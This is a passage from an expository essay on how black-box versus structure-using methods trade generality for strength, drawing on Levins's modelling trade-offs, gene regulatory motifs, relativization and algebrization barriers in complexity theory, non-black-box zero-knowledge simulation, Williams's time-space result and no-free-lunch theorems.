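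Levins also denied that adding variables always makes a model more realistic. A model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients" is vague but realistic. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium gives the model more variables but wrongly implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter.

Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defended Levins on different grounds. He argued that Orzack and Sober had refuted a claim about the formal properties of models, while Levins's claim was about people with limited abilities who build models of complex systems. The reasons Levins gave in 1966 support this reading, since measurements that would take lifetimes, computers that are too weak and answers that people can't interpret are all limits on modellers. Orzack still maintained, in *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building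 in Population Biology?"* (2005), that the claim lacks logical coherence, classifies models arbitrarily, and gives modellers no useful guidance.

Odenbaugh's reading makes the claim defensible but the trade-off less permanent. If the trade-off comes from the limits of modellers, better instruments and faster computers should relax it. Such a trade-off can't support a law that general insights must be weak, because work that is too hard for biologists in one decade may later become routine.

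Plutynski takes a middle position, and one of her examples is a result that is both very general and exact. In 1968 Motoo Kimura calculated how often neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm, spread through a whole population. Suppose a population has *N* members, each with two copies of a gene, and each copy has a chance *u* of mutating per generation. Then 2*Nu* new mutations appear per generation, and each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually replacing all the other versions. Multiplying these gives *u*, so the replacement rate equals the mutation rate, whatever the population size.

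The result applies to mice and elephants alike and gives an exact value, but it sacrifices realism. It assumes perfect neutrality and that changes at different sites on the gene are independent, which is almost never strictly true. Biologists can still use it as a baseline. If the data depart from what neutral change would produce, that is evidence of natural selection.

### Precision against generality

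Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Trade-offs in Model Building*, asked what it would mean for two aims to conflict. They distinguish three types of trade-off:

- In a **strict trade-off**, increasing either aim necessarily reduces the other.
- In an **increase trade-off**, nobody can increase both aims at once, though one may rise while the other stays the same.
- In a **Levins trade-off**, nobody can maximize both aims at once, though both may rise together up to a point.

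They also describe a looser relation, simple attenuation, in which achieving more of one aim makes the other harder to achieve. Orzack and Sober's example counts against a strict trade-off or an increase trade-off, but Levins was defending only what is now called a Levins trade-off.

Matthewson and Weisberg define precision as how finely a description specifies its parameters. They consider two kinds of generality, one based on how many actual systems the description fits and the other on which possible systems it would fit.

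The logistic growth equation, d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), shows how the proof works. It is the crowding equation with *α* equal to −*r*/*K*. Growth slows as the population approaches *K* and stops at *K*. Five hypothetical populations follow this equation, with growth rates of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85 per year.

1. The description "logistic, with *r* between 0.1 and 0.9" allows many versions of the equation, one for each value of *r* in that range. All five populations fit it.
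2. A more precise description, "logistic, with *r* between 0.4 and 0.6", allows only some of these versions and adds no new ones.
3. Any population that fits the narrower description therefore also fits the wider one, so narrowing the range can never bring in a new population.
4. Narrowing does exclude any population whose growth rate is outside the new range. Here it excludes three of the five.

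The narrower description is also stronger. Suppose *K* is 1,000 and a population currently has 100 members. The wider range implies only that the population is growing by between 9 and 81 members per year, while the narrower one implies between 36 and 54.

If the range shrinks further, to between 0.4 and 0.56, the same two populations still fit. For actual populations, precision can therefore rise without loss of generality, which makes this an increase trade-off. For possible populations it is a strict trade-off, because a population could have any of the excluded growth rates, so the narrower description fits fewer possible populations. Since both ranges contain infinitely many values, "fewer" here means that the narrower description fits only some of the possible populations that the wider one fits, and no others.

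The proof applies the argument about narrower classes to descriptions, and it holds only if the new range lies inside the old one. Replacing "between 0.7 and 1.0" with "between 0.4 and 0.6" makes the description more precise, yet it now fits two of the five populations instead of one, because the first description was a bad guess. Levins said that people with poor models could always make this kind of improvement.

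Orzack and Sober reached a different conclusion partly because they treated precision as a yes-or-no matter. When a modeller gives *α* a number to get a point prediction, the crowding equation specifies more about each population it covers, but it covers only populations with that value. Orzack and Sober noticed this loss of generality and called it trivial. Levins replied that filling in the numbers is only the last stage of making a model specific, and that generality is lost at each stage.

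### Precision is not the same as looking inside

The trade-off between precision and generality supports the slogan's claim that general results tend to be weak, but not its claim that they must come from black boxes. Modelers can specify a parameter precisely or loosely, whether or not it describes the inside of the system.

An ecologist can count the deer on an island every year, fit a logistic curve to the totals, and report that the growth rate *r* is 0.437. This description is precise, but it requires no knowledge of why deer are born or die. By contrast, Levins's theorem about uncertain environments concerns how different types of organism within a population fare in different conditions, but it makes no numerical predictions.

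As with the halting argument for computers with finite memory, a result can describe a system's internal workings without applying to fewer systems. For example, every population changes by births minus deaths, plus arrivals minus departures. If an ecologist adds one herd's birth rate, the result is stronger but applies to fewer populations. Adding the herd's total growth, which can be measured without separating births, deaths and migration, would lose just as much generality.

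All three of Levins's groups did structural analysis to some degree. Even the physicists' unrealistic equations specified which species ate which. The groups disagreed over how much of a system's internal structure to include and how precisely to describe it.

### A wiring pattern in gene networks

The feed-forward loop is a structural pattern in gene regulation that is common in organisms as different as yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. One gene regulates another when the first gene's product switches the second on or off. In this loop, gene X regulates genes Y and Z, and Y also regulates Z, so X affects Z both directly and through Y. *Modeling gene regulatory network motifs using statecharts* credits Shmoolik Mangan and Uri Alon with the influential analysis of the loop's eight possible types, which differ in whether each of the three interactions activates or represses its target.

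In one of the two most frequent types, X activates Y and Z, and Y also activates Z. Suppose Z needs both X and Y, and Y takes 10 minutes to build up after X becomes active. A signal that activates X for 4 minutes never switches on Z, because Y doesn't build up in time. A signal that lasts 30 minutes switches on Z after 10 minutes. When the signal ends, X stops acting and Z switches off at once. The loop therefore delays Z's response to the start of a signal but not to its end, and it filters out brief signals.

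To find this pattern, researchers had to look at which genes regulate which. Yet no particular gene appears in the explanation, which would also work for electrical relays wired in the same way. The explanation is general because it covers how the parts are connected and almost nothing else about them.

Finding out how widespread the loop is requires observation. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) reports that it makes up about 30% of three-gene regulatory interactions in such circuits. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles of gene regulatory networks* (2024) counted each type of the loop in 122 published models and compared the counts with those expected by chance. Coherent loops, in which the direct and indirect effects on Z go in the same direction, were abundant.

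The 2021 analysis attributes the feed-forward loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between its two routes and to how Z combines its inputs, so the wiring alone doesn't determine what the loop does. If either X or Y were enough to activate Z, Z would start at once and continue after the signal ended, for as long as enough Y remained. A statement about every feed-forward loop therefore has to be weaker than one about loops in which Z needs both inputs. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) describes the loop's value to the organism, such as filtering noisy signals, partly as a hypothesis, so biologists can be surer about how the circuit behaves than about why evolution favoured it.

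Mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts and how they are organized. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, observe that its supporters have tended to emphasize the specific parts and what each one does. They argue that researchers trying to understand patterns of connection often succeed by leaving those specifics out and using tools such as graph theory, the mathematics of networks. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) goes further and argues that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation doesn't need maximal detail. If so, researchers who choose not to treat a system as a black box can still leave out some of its internal details.

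### What researchers can measure

Rice argues in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (2025) that philosophers have paid too little attention to the practical limits that Levins started from. Modellers want parameters they can compare with available experiments and models they can apply to many systems, but each aim tends to make the other harder. In ecology, for instance, the patterns of interest may involve many species over decades, while a typical experiment covers a few square metres and a ten-year study is considered long.

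Applicability, as Rice describes it, is more like the generality of a method than that of a statement. Scientists apply the ideal gas law to gases that don't satisfy its assumptions, so counting only the systems that a model describes accurately would understate how widely scientists use it.

One of Rice's cases is Kenneth Wilson's 1994 work on how many eggs a beetle should lay on a single seed. More eggs mean more offspring, but the larvae then compete for food. Wilson ran eight experiments, including ones on how crowding affects adult weight and how long females take to lay their eggs, and compared the results with the predictions of several models. The test was detailed, but the measured values came from one population of one species.

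In 1930, R. A. Fisher represented fitness by the rate at which a type increases or decreases in a population, and derived a theorem about natural selection that he meant to apply to any organism. He admitted that nobody would ever have all the information needed to calculate how a population is actually changing, partly because there may be more genotypes to measure than organisms.

In Rice's third case, from physics, researchers avoided the trade-off. They can model a material using quantities that describe correlations among groups of particles, at a scale between single particles and the whole object. These quantities last long enough to measure with X-rays or neutrons, while many smaller-scale ones disappear too quickly. They also depend little on the finest details, so the same model works for materials that differ in those details. Economists hope to find similarly stable quantities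 when they build structural models of households and firms.

Rice concludes that the trade-off is a tendency that is stronger in some contexts than in others. Three chosen cases can't establish how common each outcome is, but the physics example shows that the conflict isn't universal. Physicists looked inside the material and found quantities that were both measurable and widely shared. They could do this because of how those materials behave and which instruments they had, so modellers in other fields can't assume they could do the same.

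## Proofs that treat computations as black boxes

Biologists face trade-offs partly because they can measure so little of what they study. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, define their machines completely, so they don't have this difficulty. This has allowed them to prove that one kind of black-box reasoning cannot answer certain questions, and later to answer some of those questions using facts about how machines work inside.

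Their best-known question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as at most *n*² or *n*³ steps on every input of length *n*. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in a polynomial number of steps.

One problem in NP is whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. A network of 20 points can have about 6 × 10¹⁶ such trips, but checking a proposed one only requires checking 20 links. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can solve the problem and ignore the certificate. It is not known whether NP contains any problems outside P.

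### Machines with an oracle

Theorists study how much a proof depends on the workings of a computer by imagining an ordinary Turing machine with an extra tape and choosing a set *X* of strings of 0s and 1s. The machine can write a string on the extra tape and, one step later, receive the answer to whether that string is in *X*. The set *X* is called an oracle. P with oracle *X* is the class of problems that such machines can solve in polynomial time, and NP with oracle *X* is defined in the same way.

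A statement relativizes if it stays true whenever all machines have the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. A proof relativizes if its reasoning still works in every such case. Two of the field's oldest methods usually produce proofs of this kind:

- In a **simulation**, one machine runs another step by step. If the simulated machine makes a query, the simulating machine makes the same query and carries on.
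- In a **diagonalization**, the theorist goes through a list of all machines and constructs a problem that each of them gets wrong on at least one input, usually by running the machine and reversing its answer.

Neither method normally depends on what a machine can do in a single step. For example, the proof that no program can solve the halting problem relativizes, as does the proof of Rice's theorem. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues compare adding an oracle to a machine with adding axioms to a proof system. Each step can achieve more, but the reasoning that connects the steps stays the same.

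### Two oracles with opposite answers

In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975), Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal NP and another that makes them different.

The first oracle, *A*, can be any problem that is complete for PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if a fast program can translate every other problem in PSPACE into a question about it. The argument takes three steps:

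1. Take any problem in NP with oracle *A*. A program with polynomial memory and no oracle can solve it by trying every possible certificate in turn and reusing the same memory each time. When the checker would query *A*, the program works out the answer itself, which it can do because *A* is in PSPACE.
2. Take any problem in PSPACE. A fast machine with oracle *A* can solve it by translating it into a question about *A* and making one query.
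3. So everything in NP with oracle *A* is in PSPACE, and everything in PSPACE is in P with oracle *A*. With this oracle, P and NP are the same class.

Baker and colleagues also built such an oracle directly, with a definition that looks circular. Each string in the oracle encodes a checking machine, an input and a row of *n* zeros, where the machine, *using this same oracle*, accepts the input in fewer than *n* steps. The definition works because a machine cannot write a query of *n* or more symbols in fewer than *n* steps, so whether a string belongs to the oracle depends only on shorter strings.

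The second oracle, *B*, has to separate the two classes. The separating problem is to decide, given an input of length *n*, whether *B* contains any string of length *n*. This problem is in NP with oracle *B* because the string is a certificate that one query can confirm. Baker and colleagues construct *B* in stages so that every polynomial-time machine gets the problem wrong at least once. They start with *B* empty and list all the machines. Suppose the next machine on the list always stops in fewer than *n*³ steps.

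1. Choose a length at which the machine can't query every string, and which is greater than any length that came up at an earlier stage. Length 20 will do if no earlier stage reached it. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of that length, and a machine limited to 20³ = 8,000 steps can query at most 8,000 of them.
2. Run the machine on a row of 20 zeros, and answer its queries from *B* as it stands. *B* has no strings of length 20 yet, so every query about one gets the answer "no".
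3. If the machine's final answer is "yes", add no strings of length 20. The machine is then wrong.
4. If its final answer is "no", add the first string of length 20 that it didn't query. At least 1,040,576 strings are available. The machine is wrong again, and since it never queried the new string, adding it doesn't change how the machine runs.
5. Go on to the next machine, using only lengths above 1,048,576. The earlier machine couldn't write such a long query in 8,000 steps, so nothing added later can correct its answer.

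Step 4 uses the same reasoning as the search through an unsorted list, where the missing number may always be in a position that the searcher hasn't read. The length must be large enough that the machine can't query every string of that length. At length 9, a limit of *n*³ allows 729 steps, enough to query all 512 strings if each query took one step. But 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any polynomial, so a suitable length exists for every machine on the list.

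### What the two oracles rule out

A relativizing proof that P equals NP would also apply to machines with oracle *B*, for which the conclusion is false. A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would fail in the same way for oracle *A*. So no relativizing proof can settle the question, although a successful proof could still contain relativizing parts.

Baker and colleagues concluded that ordinary diagonalization was unlikely to be enough to separate the classes, and that no general method of simulating certificate-guessing machines would show that they are equal. They expected more from studying natural, specific problems than from "constructions of a more general nature". This is an early case of researchers giving up some generality because they had proved the general method too weak.

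The result depends on how machines consult the oracle. Baker and colleagues report an observation by Paul Morris about machines that must read the oracle's strings from a tape, in order, instead of querying any string they like. If P equals NP without an oracle, the two classes are also equal for these machines with every oracle. Finding an oracle that separates the classes for these machines, as *B* does for ordinary ones, would therefore prove that P differs from NP.

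Hartmanis and colleagues describe a similar finding by Book, Long and Selman. If the total number of queries across all certificates must be polynomial, as it is for an ordinary machine, a separating oracle would again prove outright that P differs from NP. In the construction of *B*, an ordinary machine can query only 8,000 strings of length 20, but the possible certificates together cover all 1,048,576. *B* therefore shows, in part, that the two kinds of machine have unequal access to the oracle.

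### A formal argument for opening the box

In July 2022, Adam Shimi used this barrier in a discussion about how to do AI alignment research. He was commenting on Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), which advises researchers to study the internal structure of neural networks and not to stop at black-box experiments or theorems about behaviour. Wentworth argues that researchers who treat networks as black boxes are usually avoiding the hard parts of the problem, and that looking inside gives them much richer data because they can observe every part directly.

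Shimi offered the relativization barrier as "one formal example" of the first reason. He said it shows that techniques that treat algorithms as black boxes, ignoring their structure, cannot prove P different from NP. He also suggested starting with theorems about behaviour, because the properties of interest often make more sense in those terms. Wentworth accepted that as a starting point but didn't think the work should end there.

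The example is useful because it backs a piece of research advice with a proof that, for at least one important question, a very general style of reasoning isn't enough. Showing that black-box study of neural networks has a similar limit would need a separate argument, because the barrier applies to proofs about all machines, while interpretability researchers usually want to learn about particular ones.

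The phrase "treats algorithms as black boxes" also describes relativizing proofs only approximately. The proof of Rice's theorem relativizes, even though it inserts one program's text into another, which would be impossible if the program were a black box. A relativizing proof can't use any fact about how little an ordinary machine does in one step.

### The first theorem to break the pattern

For years, theorists treated a pair of conflicting oracles as a sign that a problem was out of reach. In 1984, John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had yet solved such a problem. But in December 1989, news of a counterexample spread by e-mail.

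It concerned interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that can toss coins but must finish in polynomial time. A problem is in the class IP if the prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is "yes", and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier that the answer is "yes" when it is "no".

Lund, Karloff, Fortnow and Nisan showed that IP contains a large family of problems, including all of NP, and Shamir soon extended their method to prove that IP equals PSPACE. As Hartmanis and colleagues point out, Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle that makes this equation false, so the proof could not relativize.

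#### The sum-check protocol

The proof relies on the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum with an enormous number of terms without adding them up.

For example, a prover might claim to know how many of the four assignments of 1 (true) and 0 (false) to *x* and *y* make the logical formula "*x* or *y*" true. The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial, *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up *g* over the four assignments gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. But *g* also has values at points such as (7, 10), which don't correspond to any assignment of true and false. Both parties do their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

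1. The prover claims that the sum is 3 and sends a polynomial in one variable, *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1), which simplifies to *X* + 1.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. They are 1 and 2, so it passes.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in place of *X*. The prover now has to justify the claim that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 8.
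4. The prover sends *g*(7, *Y*), which is 7 − 6*Y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 1, which add up to 8.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 10. The prover's polynomial gives 7 − 60 = −53, or 48 modulo 101. The verifier calculates *g*(7, 10) directly from the formula, also gets 48, and accepts.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims the sum is 4. Sending *X* + 1 would expose the lie at once, so the prover sends another polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2*X* + 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point. These two meet at 0, so unless the verifier picks 0, the prover is left with another false claim. If the verifier picks 7, for example, the prover has to justify a sum of 15 when the true value is 8.

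The prover can lie again in the second round, with the same small chance of escaping detection. At the end, the verifier compares the prover's value with the real *g* and detects the lie. The prover's total chance of success is at most 2 in 101.

With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If the polynomial has degree at most 50 in each variable and the parties use a prime above 10¹⁵ instead of 101, a dishonest prover succeeds with probability at most 5 in a trillion.

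#### From a formula to all of PSPACE

The proof stops treating the computation as a black box at the last check. To evaluate *g* at (7, 10), the verifier needs the formula so that it can replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. An oracle answers queries about strings of 0s and 1s, but it doesn't come with a formula and has no value at (7, 10).

The method covers all of PSPACE because each step of any Turing machine depends only on the machine's current state and the few symbols under its heads, so a short formula can describe the step. Theorists can use phrases such as "for every *x*" and "there is a *y*" to combine these formulas into one that describes a whole polynomial-memory computation. Shamir's proof also turns these phrases into products and sums, and keeps the degree of the polynomials from growing too large.

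The other half of the equation, that every problem in IP is in PSPACE, is easier to prove. A program with polynomial memory can go through every possible exchange of messages, one at a time, and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier.

Hartmanis and colleagues call the shared property "coherence". Each configuration of an ordinary machine follows from the previous one by a small, local change. An oracle destroys coherence because a single step may depend on every symbol of a long query.

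The proof shows that IP = PSPACE for machines without an oracle, but the equality fails with some oracles. Hartmanis and colleagues report that it fails with almost every random oracle, meaning one built by tossing a coin for each string to decide whether to include it.

Whether the theorem is less general than a relativizing one depends on the class of cases considered. It covers fewer imaginary machines, but it does cover every problem in PSPACE and every real program that uses a polynomial amount of memory, because all of these have the structure the proof uses.

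The extra generality of a relativizing theorem can still be useful. Someone whose program calls an unknown component, such as a remote service, can apply the theorem without finding out what the component does. But for questions about the power of ordinary computation, requiring this generality rules out every argument that could give the right answer.

### Algebrization

The only fact sum-check uses about a computation's structure is that a low-degree polynomial can represent it. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson asked what could be proved using that fact, and found a second barrier, which they called algebrization.

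They imagined an oracle that comes with a polynomial. Take an ordinary oracle for strings of length 2 that contains 01, 10 and 11 but not 00. The polynomial *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 on the three strings in the oracle and 0 on 00. A machine with the extended oracle can also query the polynomial at the point (7, 10) and get 48 modulo 101. The verifier needed this value for the final check in the sum-check protocol.

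A proof that one class is contained in another algebrizes if it still works for every oracle when machines for the first class get the ordinary oracle and machines for the second get the extended one. For a proof that the first class is not contained in the second, machines for the first class get the extended oracle and machines for the second get the ordinary one. Under these rules, the proof that IP equals PSPACE works for every oracle.

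P and NP are again equal with some extended oracles and different with others. If the ordinary oracle is complete for PSPACE, a program with polynomial memory can also compute a suitable extension, so the earlier argument still makes P and NP equal. To separate them, Aaronson and Wigderson adapted the earlier stage-by-stage construction. A polynomial can be 0 at every point a machine has queried and 1 at some string it hasn't, so even with the extended oracle, a fast machine can miss the one string that determines the answer.

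Proofs can therefore use some of a computation's structure without using all of it. A proof that uses one widely shared structural fact can settle whether IP equals PSPACE and still be too weak to settle P versus NP. Both barriers apply to types of proof, and neither is evidence about whether P equals NP.

### A simulator that uses the adversary's code

Cryptographers also faced a black-box barrier in the study of zero-knowledge proofs. Suppose Bob knows a round trip through a network and wants to convince Alice that one exists without revealing anything about the route. Alice may be dishonest and send whatever messages she thinks will extract information.

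To show that Alice learns nothing, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that doesn't know the route but can produce a conversation that Alice couldn't efficiently tell apart from a real one with Bob. If she could have produced the conversation herself, it gave her no new knowledge. A simulator must exist for every efficient strategy Alice might use.

Nearly all the simulators that cryptographers had built used Alice's program as a black box and relied on a technique called rewinding. The simulator prepares for one of her possible questions. If she asks a different one, it returns her program to an earlier point and tries again. It publishes only the successful attempt. *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak, 2008) compares this to editing a film so that a poor basketball player appears to score ten times in a row.

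Rewinding has provable limits. They apply to protocols with a fixed number of messages and a negligible chance that a cheating prover succeeds, for any problem that a fast randomized program can't already solve. Barak lists three further properties that no such protocol can have if its simulator treats the verifier as a black box:

- **Public coins.** The verifier's messages consist only of random bits. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that a black-box simulator can't achieve this.
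- **Safety in simultaneous runs.** The protocol remains zero-knowledge when *n* copies run at once, where *n* is the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the system is to break. Canetti, Kilian, Petrank and Rosen proved this impossible for black-box simulators.
- **A firm time limit.** The simulator always finishes in polynomial time, instead of doing so only on average. Barak and Lindell proved this impossible for black-box simulators after Barak had achieved it by other means.

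Barak's 2001 protocol has all three properties. Its simulator works for every efficient verifier, including one that starts with extra information.

#### How the protocol works

A simplified version shows the main idea using a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The recipient can't see what is inside, and the sender can't change it later. Suppose the security parameter is 100.

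1. Bob sends Alice a commitment to a meaningless string of 300 zeros.
2. Alice replies with a random string *r* of 100 bits.
3. Bob proves to Alice that at least one of two statements is true, using a method that hides which one. The first is that the network has a round trip. The second is that the envelope contains a program that outputs *r* within a set time when its input is the commitment from step 1.

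Bob can complete step 3 because he knows a route. A cheat who doesn't know one would need the second statement to be true, which would require putting a suitable program in the envelope before seeing *r*. That program produces at most one output for that input, so the chance that it matches Alice's random reply is no more than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Unlike Bob, the simulator has the code of Alice's program. It fixes the random choices in that code and puts the code in the envelope. Alice's reply is by definition what her program outputs when it receives the envelope, so the second statement is true, and the simulator can prove it honestly without knowing any route. The envelope hides its contents and the proof hides which statement is true, so the conversation looks like one with Bob.

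A black-box simulator can run Alice's program as often as it likes, but it doesn't have her code to commit to. It can't easily work out the code from her replies either, because her program could compute each reply with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Each new commitment would then get a new, unpredictable reply.

This simplified version handles only verifiers whose programs are at most 200 bits long, twice the security parameter. For the full result, Barak uses collision-resistant hash functions, which turn a long text into a short fingerprint so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. He also needs a proof system in which the verifier can quickly check a claim about a much longer computation. The result therefore depends on the assumption that such hash functions exist, and the protocol is sound only against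 cheats with limited computing power.

#### What the code contributes

Barak observes that the simulator arguably does not reverse-engineer Alice's program, although it puts the code through some complicated transformations. It needs the program to exist as text, as every efficient verifier's program does. As with IP and PSPACE, a proof that uses internal structure covers the whole intended class and gives a stronger guarantee.

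Hoyrup and Rojas found that code adds very little to an oracle when running time is ignored. But Barak's simulator has to finish quickly, so having the program instead of having to search for it matters a great deal.

A simulator that needs the verifier's program is less general than a black-box simulator, which would also work on a verifier with no available program, such as a sealed physical device that someone could reset. This loss matters little to cryptographers, because they already define their adversaries as efficient programs.

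In *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge*, Barak, Lindell and Vadhan prove new impossibility results that apply to all simulators, even those that use the verifier's code. Their proofs rely on complexity assumptions that cryptographers don't commonly use, but they also show that such assumptions are necessary for these results.

Barak compares impossibility results for black-box methods to oracle results in complexity theory, and argues that neither is strong evidence that a goal is impossible in the real world. Black-box impossibility results are still useful for choosing a research method, because they identify goals that require non-black-box methods.

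### Simulating time with less memory

Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had broken the relativization barrier in the 1970s, before the 1989 results. They proved that a machine with several tapes that runs for *t* steps never needs more than about *t*/log *t* units of memory. A machine can therefore solve more problems with a given amount of memory than with the same amount of time.

Hartmanis and colleagues construct an oracle that makes time and memory equally powerful, so this conclusion is false relative to that oracle. The 1970s proof therefore doesn't relativize, even though its methods are essentially simulation and diagonalization, which people had expected to produce relativizing proofs. Hartmanis and colleagues are surprised that nobody had presented the theorem as a serious challenge to the barrier.

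*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced the memory to about √(*t* log *t*). With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, the older bound for a trillion steps is 25 billion units of memory and the new one is 6.3 million.

The method divides the run into blocks of *b* steps. A machine can move only a short distance along its tapes in one block, so the result of a block depends on a few short stretches of tape from earlier blocks. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, and so on back to the start. These dependencies form a tree with up to about *t*/*b* levels, whose root contains the machine's final answer.

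The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores about *b* bits at each level, which adds up to *t*, so it saves no space. A procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 reuses the same *b* bits at every level and adds only about log *b* bits per level. With a trillion steps and blocks of 6.3 million, there are roughly 159,000 levels with 23 extra bits each, or 3.6 million bits. Adding the reused block brings the total to about 10 million bits instead of a trillion.

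Williams states that the theorem doesn't relativize. A machine that runs for a trillion steps can write a query nearly a trillion symbols long, and a simulating machine with a few million units of memory can't store it. He also proves a version that holds for every oracle, provided no query is longer than about √*t* × log *t* symbols, or 40 million in this example. The simulation uses about that much memory. Each query then fits inside one stretch of tape, and the Cook–Mertz procedure treats the function that calculates each block as a black box.

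So the proof, like a population geneticist's model, opens the system at one level and keeps it closed at another. It uses the fact that a tape head moves only one place at a time, and it ignores what the machine is calculating. Williams extends the result to tapes with more dimensions, where a head has more places to go in the same number of steps. The guarantee gets weaker as the machine's access to its memory becomes freer:

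| Machine's memory | Memory needed to simulate *t* steps | For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| One tape | √*t* | 1 million |
| Several tapes | √(*t* log *t*) | 6.3 million |
| Several two-dimensional tapes | (*t* log *t*)^(2/3) | 1.2 billion |
| Several three-dimensional tapes | (*t* log *t*)^(3/4) | 16 billion |
| Random access, in any order | *t*/log *t* | 25 billion |

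The first row is a result from 1968, and the last comes from extensions of the 1970s work. All five results depend on structure but still show the trade-off between the size of a class and the strength of what one can prove about it. Part of this trade-off may disappear, because these are the best simulations anyone had found, and they don't prove that better ones are impossible. Williams left open whether random-access machines allow a similar saving, except where one can calculate in advance which memory locations the machine will use.

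The method also works on circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, applied tree evaluation to circuits directly and showed that a circuit with *s* gates can be evaluated with only about √(*s* log *s*) memory. Since circuits can represent the runs of Turing machines, this also gives a slightly weaker version of Williams's theorem.

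Barriers can discourage useful work. Williams was glad that Cook and Mertz found their procedure before he discovered the connection between tree evaluation and time. He thinks that if the connection had come first, theorists would probably have read it as a sign that efficient tree evaluation was out of reach, because an efficient procedure would have led to a better simulation than one that no one had improved on in 50 years.

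The new bound implies that some problems solvable with memory proportional to *n* require more than *n*^1.99 steps on a machine with several tapes. Proving that P differs from PSPACE would require reducing the memory much further, below every fixed power of *t*. Applying the simulation again inside each block is the natural way to try this, but the Cook–Mertz procedure needs the values of a polynomial that extends the block's function, and running the block once doesn't supply them. The known way to calculate such a value takes time exponential in *b*, and Williams expects the calculation to be difficult with little memory.

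## Search and optimization with and without structure

In search and optimization, mathematicians can often calculate how much is lost by treating a system as a black box. They compare the number of queries a black-box method needs with the number of steps needed by a method that also uses knowledge about the problem. The relativization barrier rules out a type of proof but doesn't measure this loss.

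### No free lunch

The extreme case is a search with no knowledge of the problem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of points and a function that gives each point a value from a finite list. A search algorithm queries one point at a time and chooses the next one using only the values it has found so far. They judge algorithms by the values they find and don't count repeat visits to the same point.

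"No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" proves that any two algorithms perform equally well after the same number of queries, averaged over all possible functions. An algorithm that climbs towards higher values is therefore no better on average at finding a high value than one that descends towards lower values or one that picks points at random.

We can check the smallest interesting case by hand. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of two points, *a* and *b*. There are four such functions and only two fixed search algorithms, because after the first query only one point is left.

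| Function | Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Values found, starting at *a* | Values found, starting at *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the last two columns contains the same four sequences once. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. For example, each algorithm finds a 1 on its first query for two of the four functions.

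With more points, an algorithm can choose its next point based on the values it has found, but this doesn't help. Suppose there are three points and the first has the value 1. Four of the eight possible functions remain. Two of them have a 1 at the second point and two have a 1 at the third, so the first value gives no reason to check one of these points before the other.

The tie can disappear if the searcher knows something about the function. If the value at *b* is never lower than the value at *a*, function 3 is impossible. Starting at *b* then finds a 1 immediately for two of the three remaining functions, while starting at *a* does so for only one. But some restrictions don't help, and the algorithms tie again if only functions 2 and 3 are possible. Wolpert and Macready note that the theorem still holds for a class of functions that contains every rearrangement of the same values.

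The standard reply to the theorem is that people don't draw their problems evenly from all functions. Almost all functions are tables without any pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 1,000 points. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of these functions can be computed by such a program. The functions that people want to optimize, such as the length of a delivery route, usually have much shorter descriptions.

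Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces an even mixture of all functions, but they add that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm. The searcher has to know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that uses it. For instance, an algorithm that assumes neighbouring points have similar values may do badly on a function that alternates between high and low, even though alternation is a simple pattern. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, complain that many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how their algorithms escaped the theorem.

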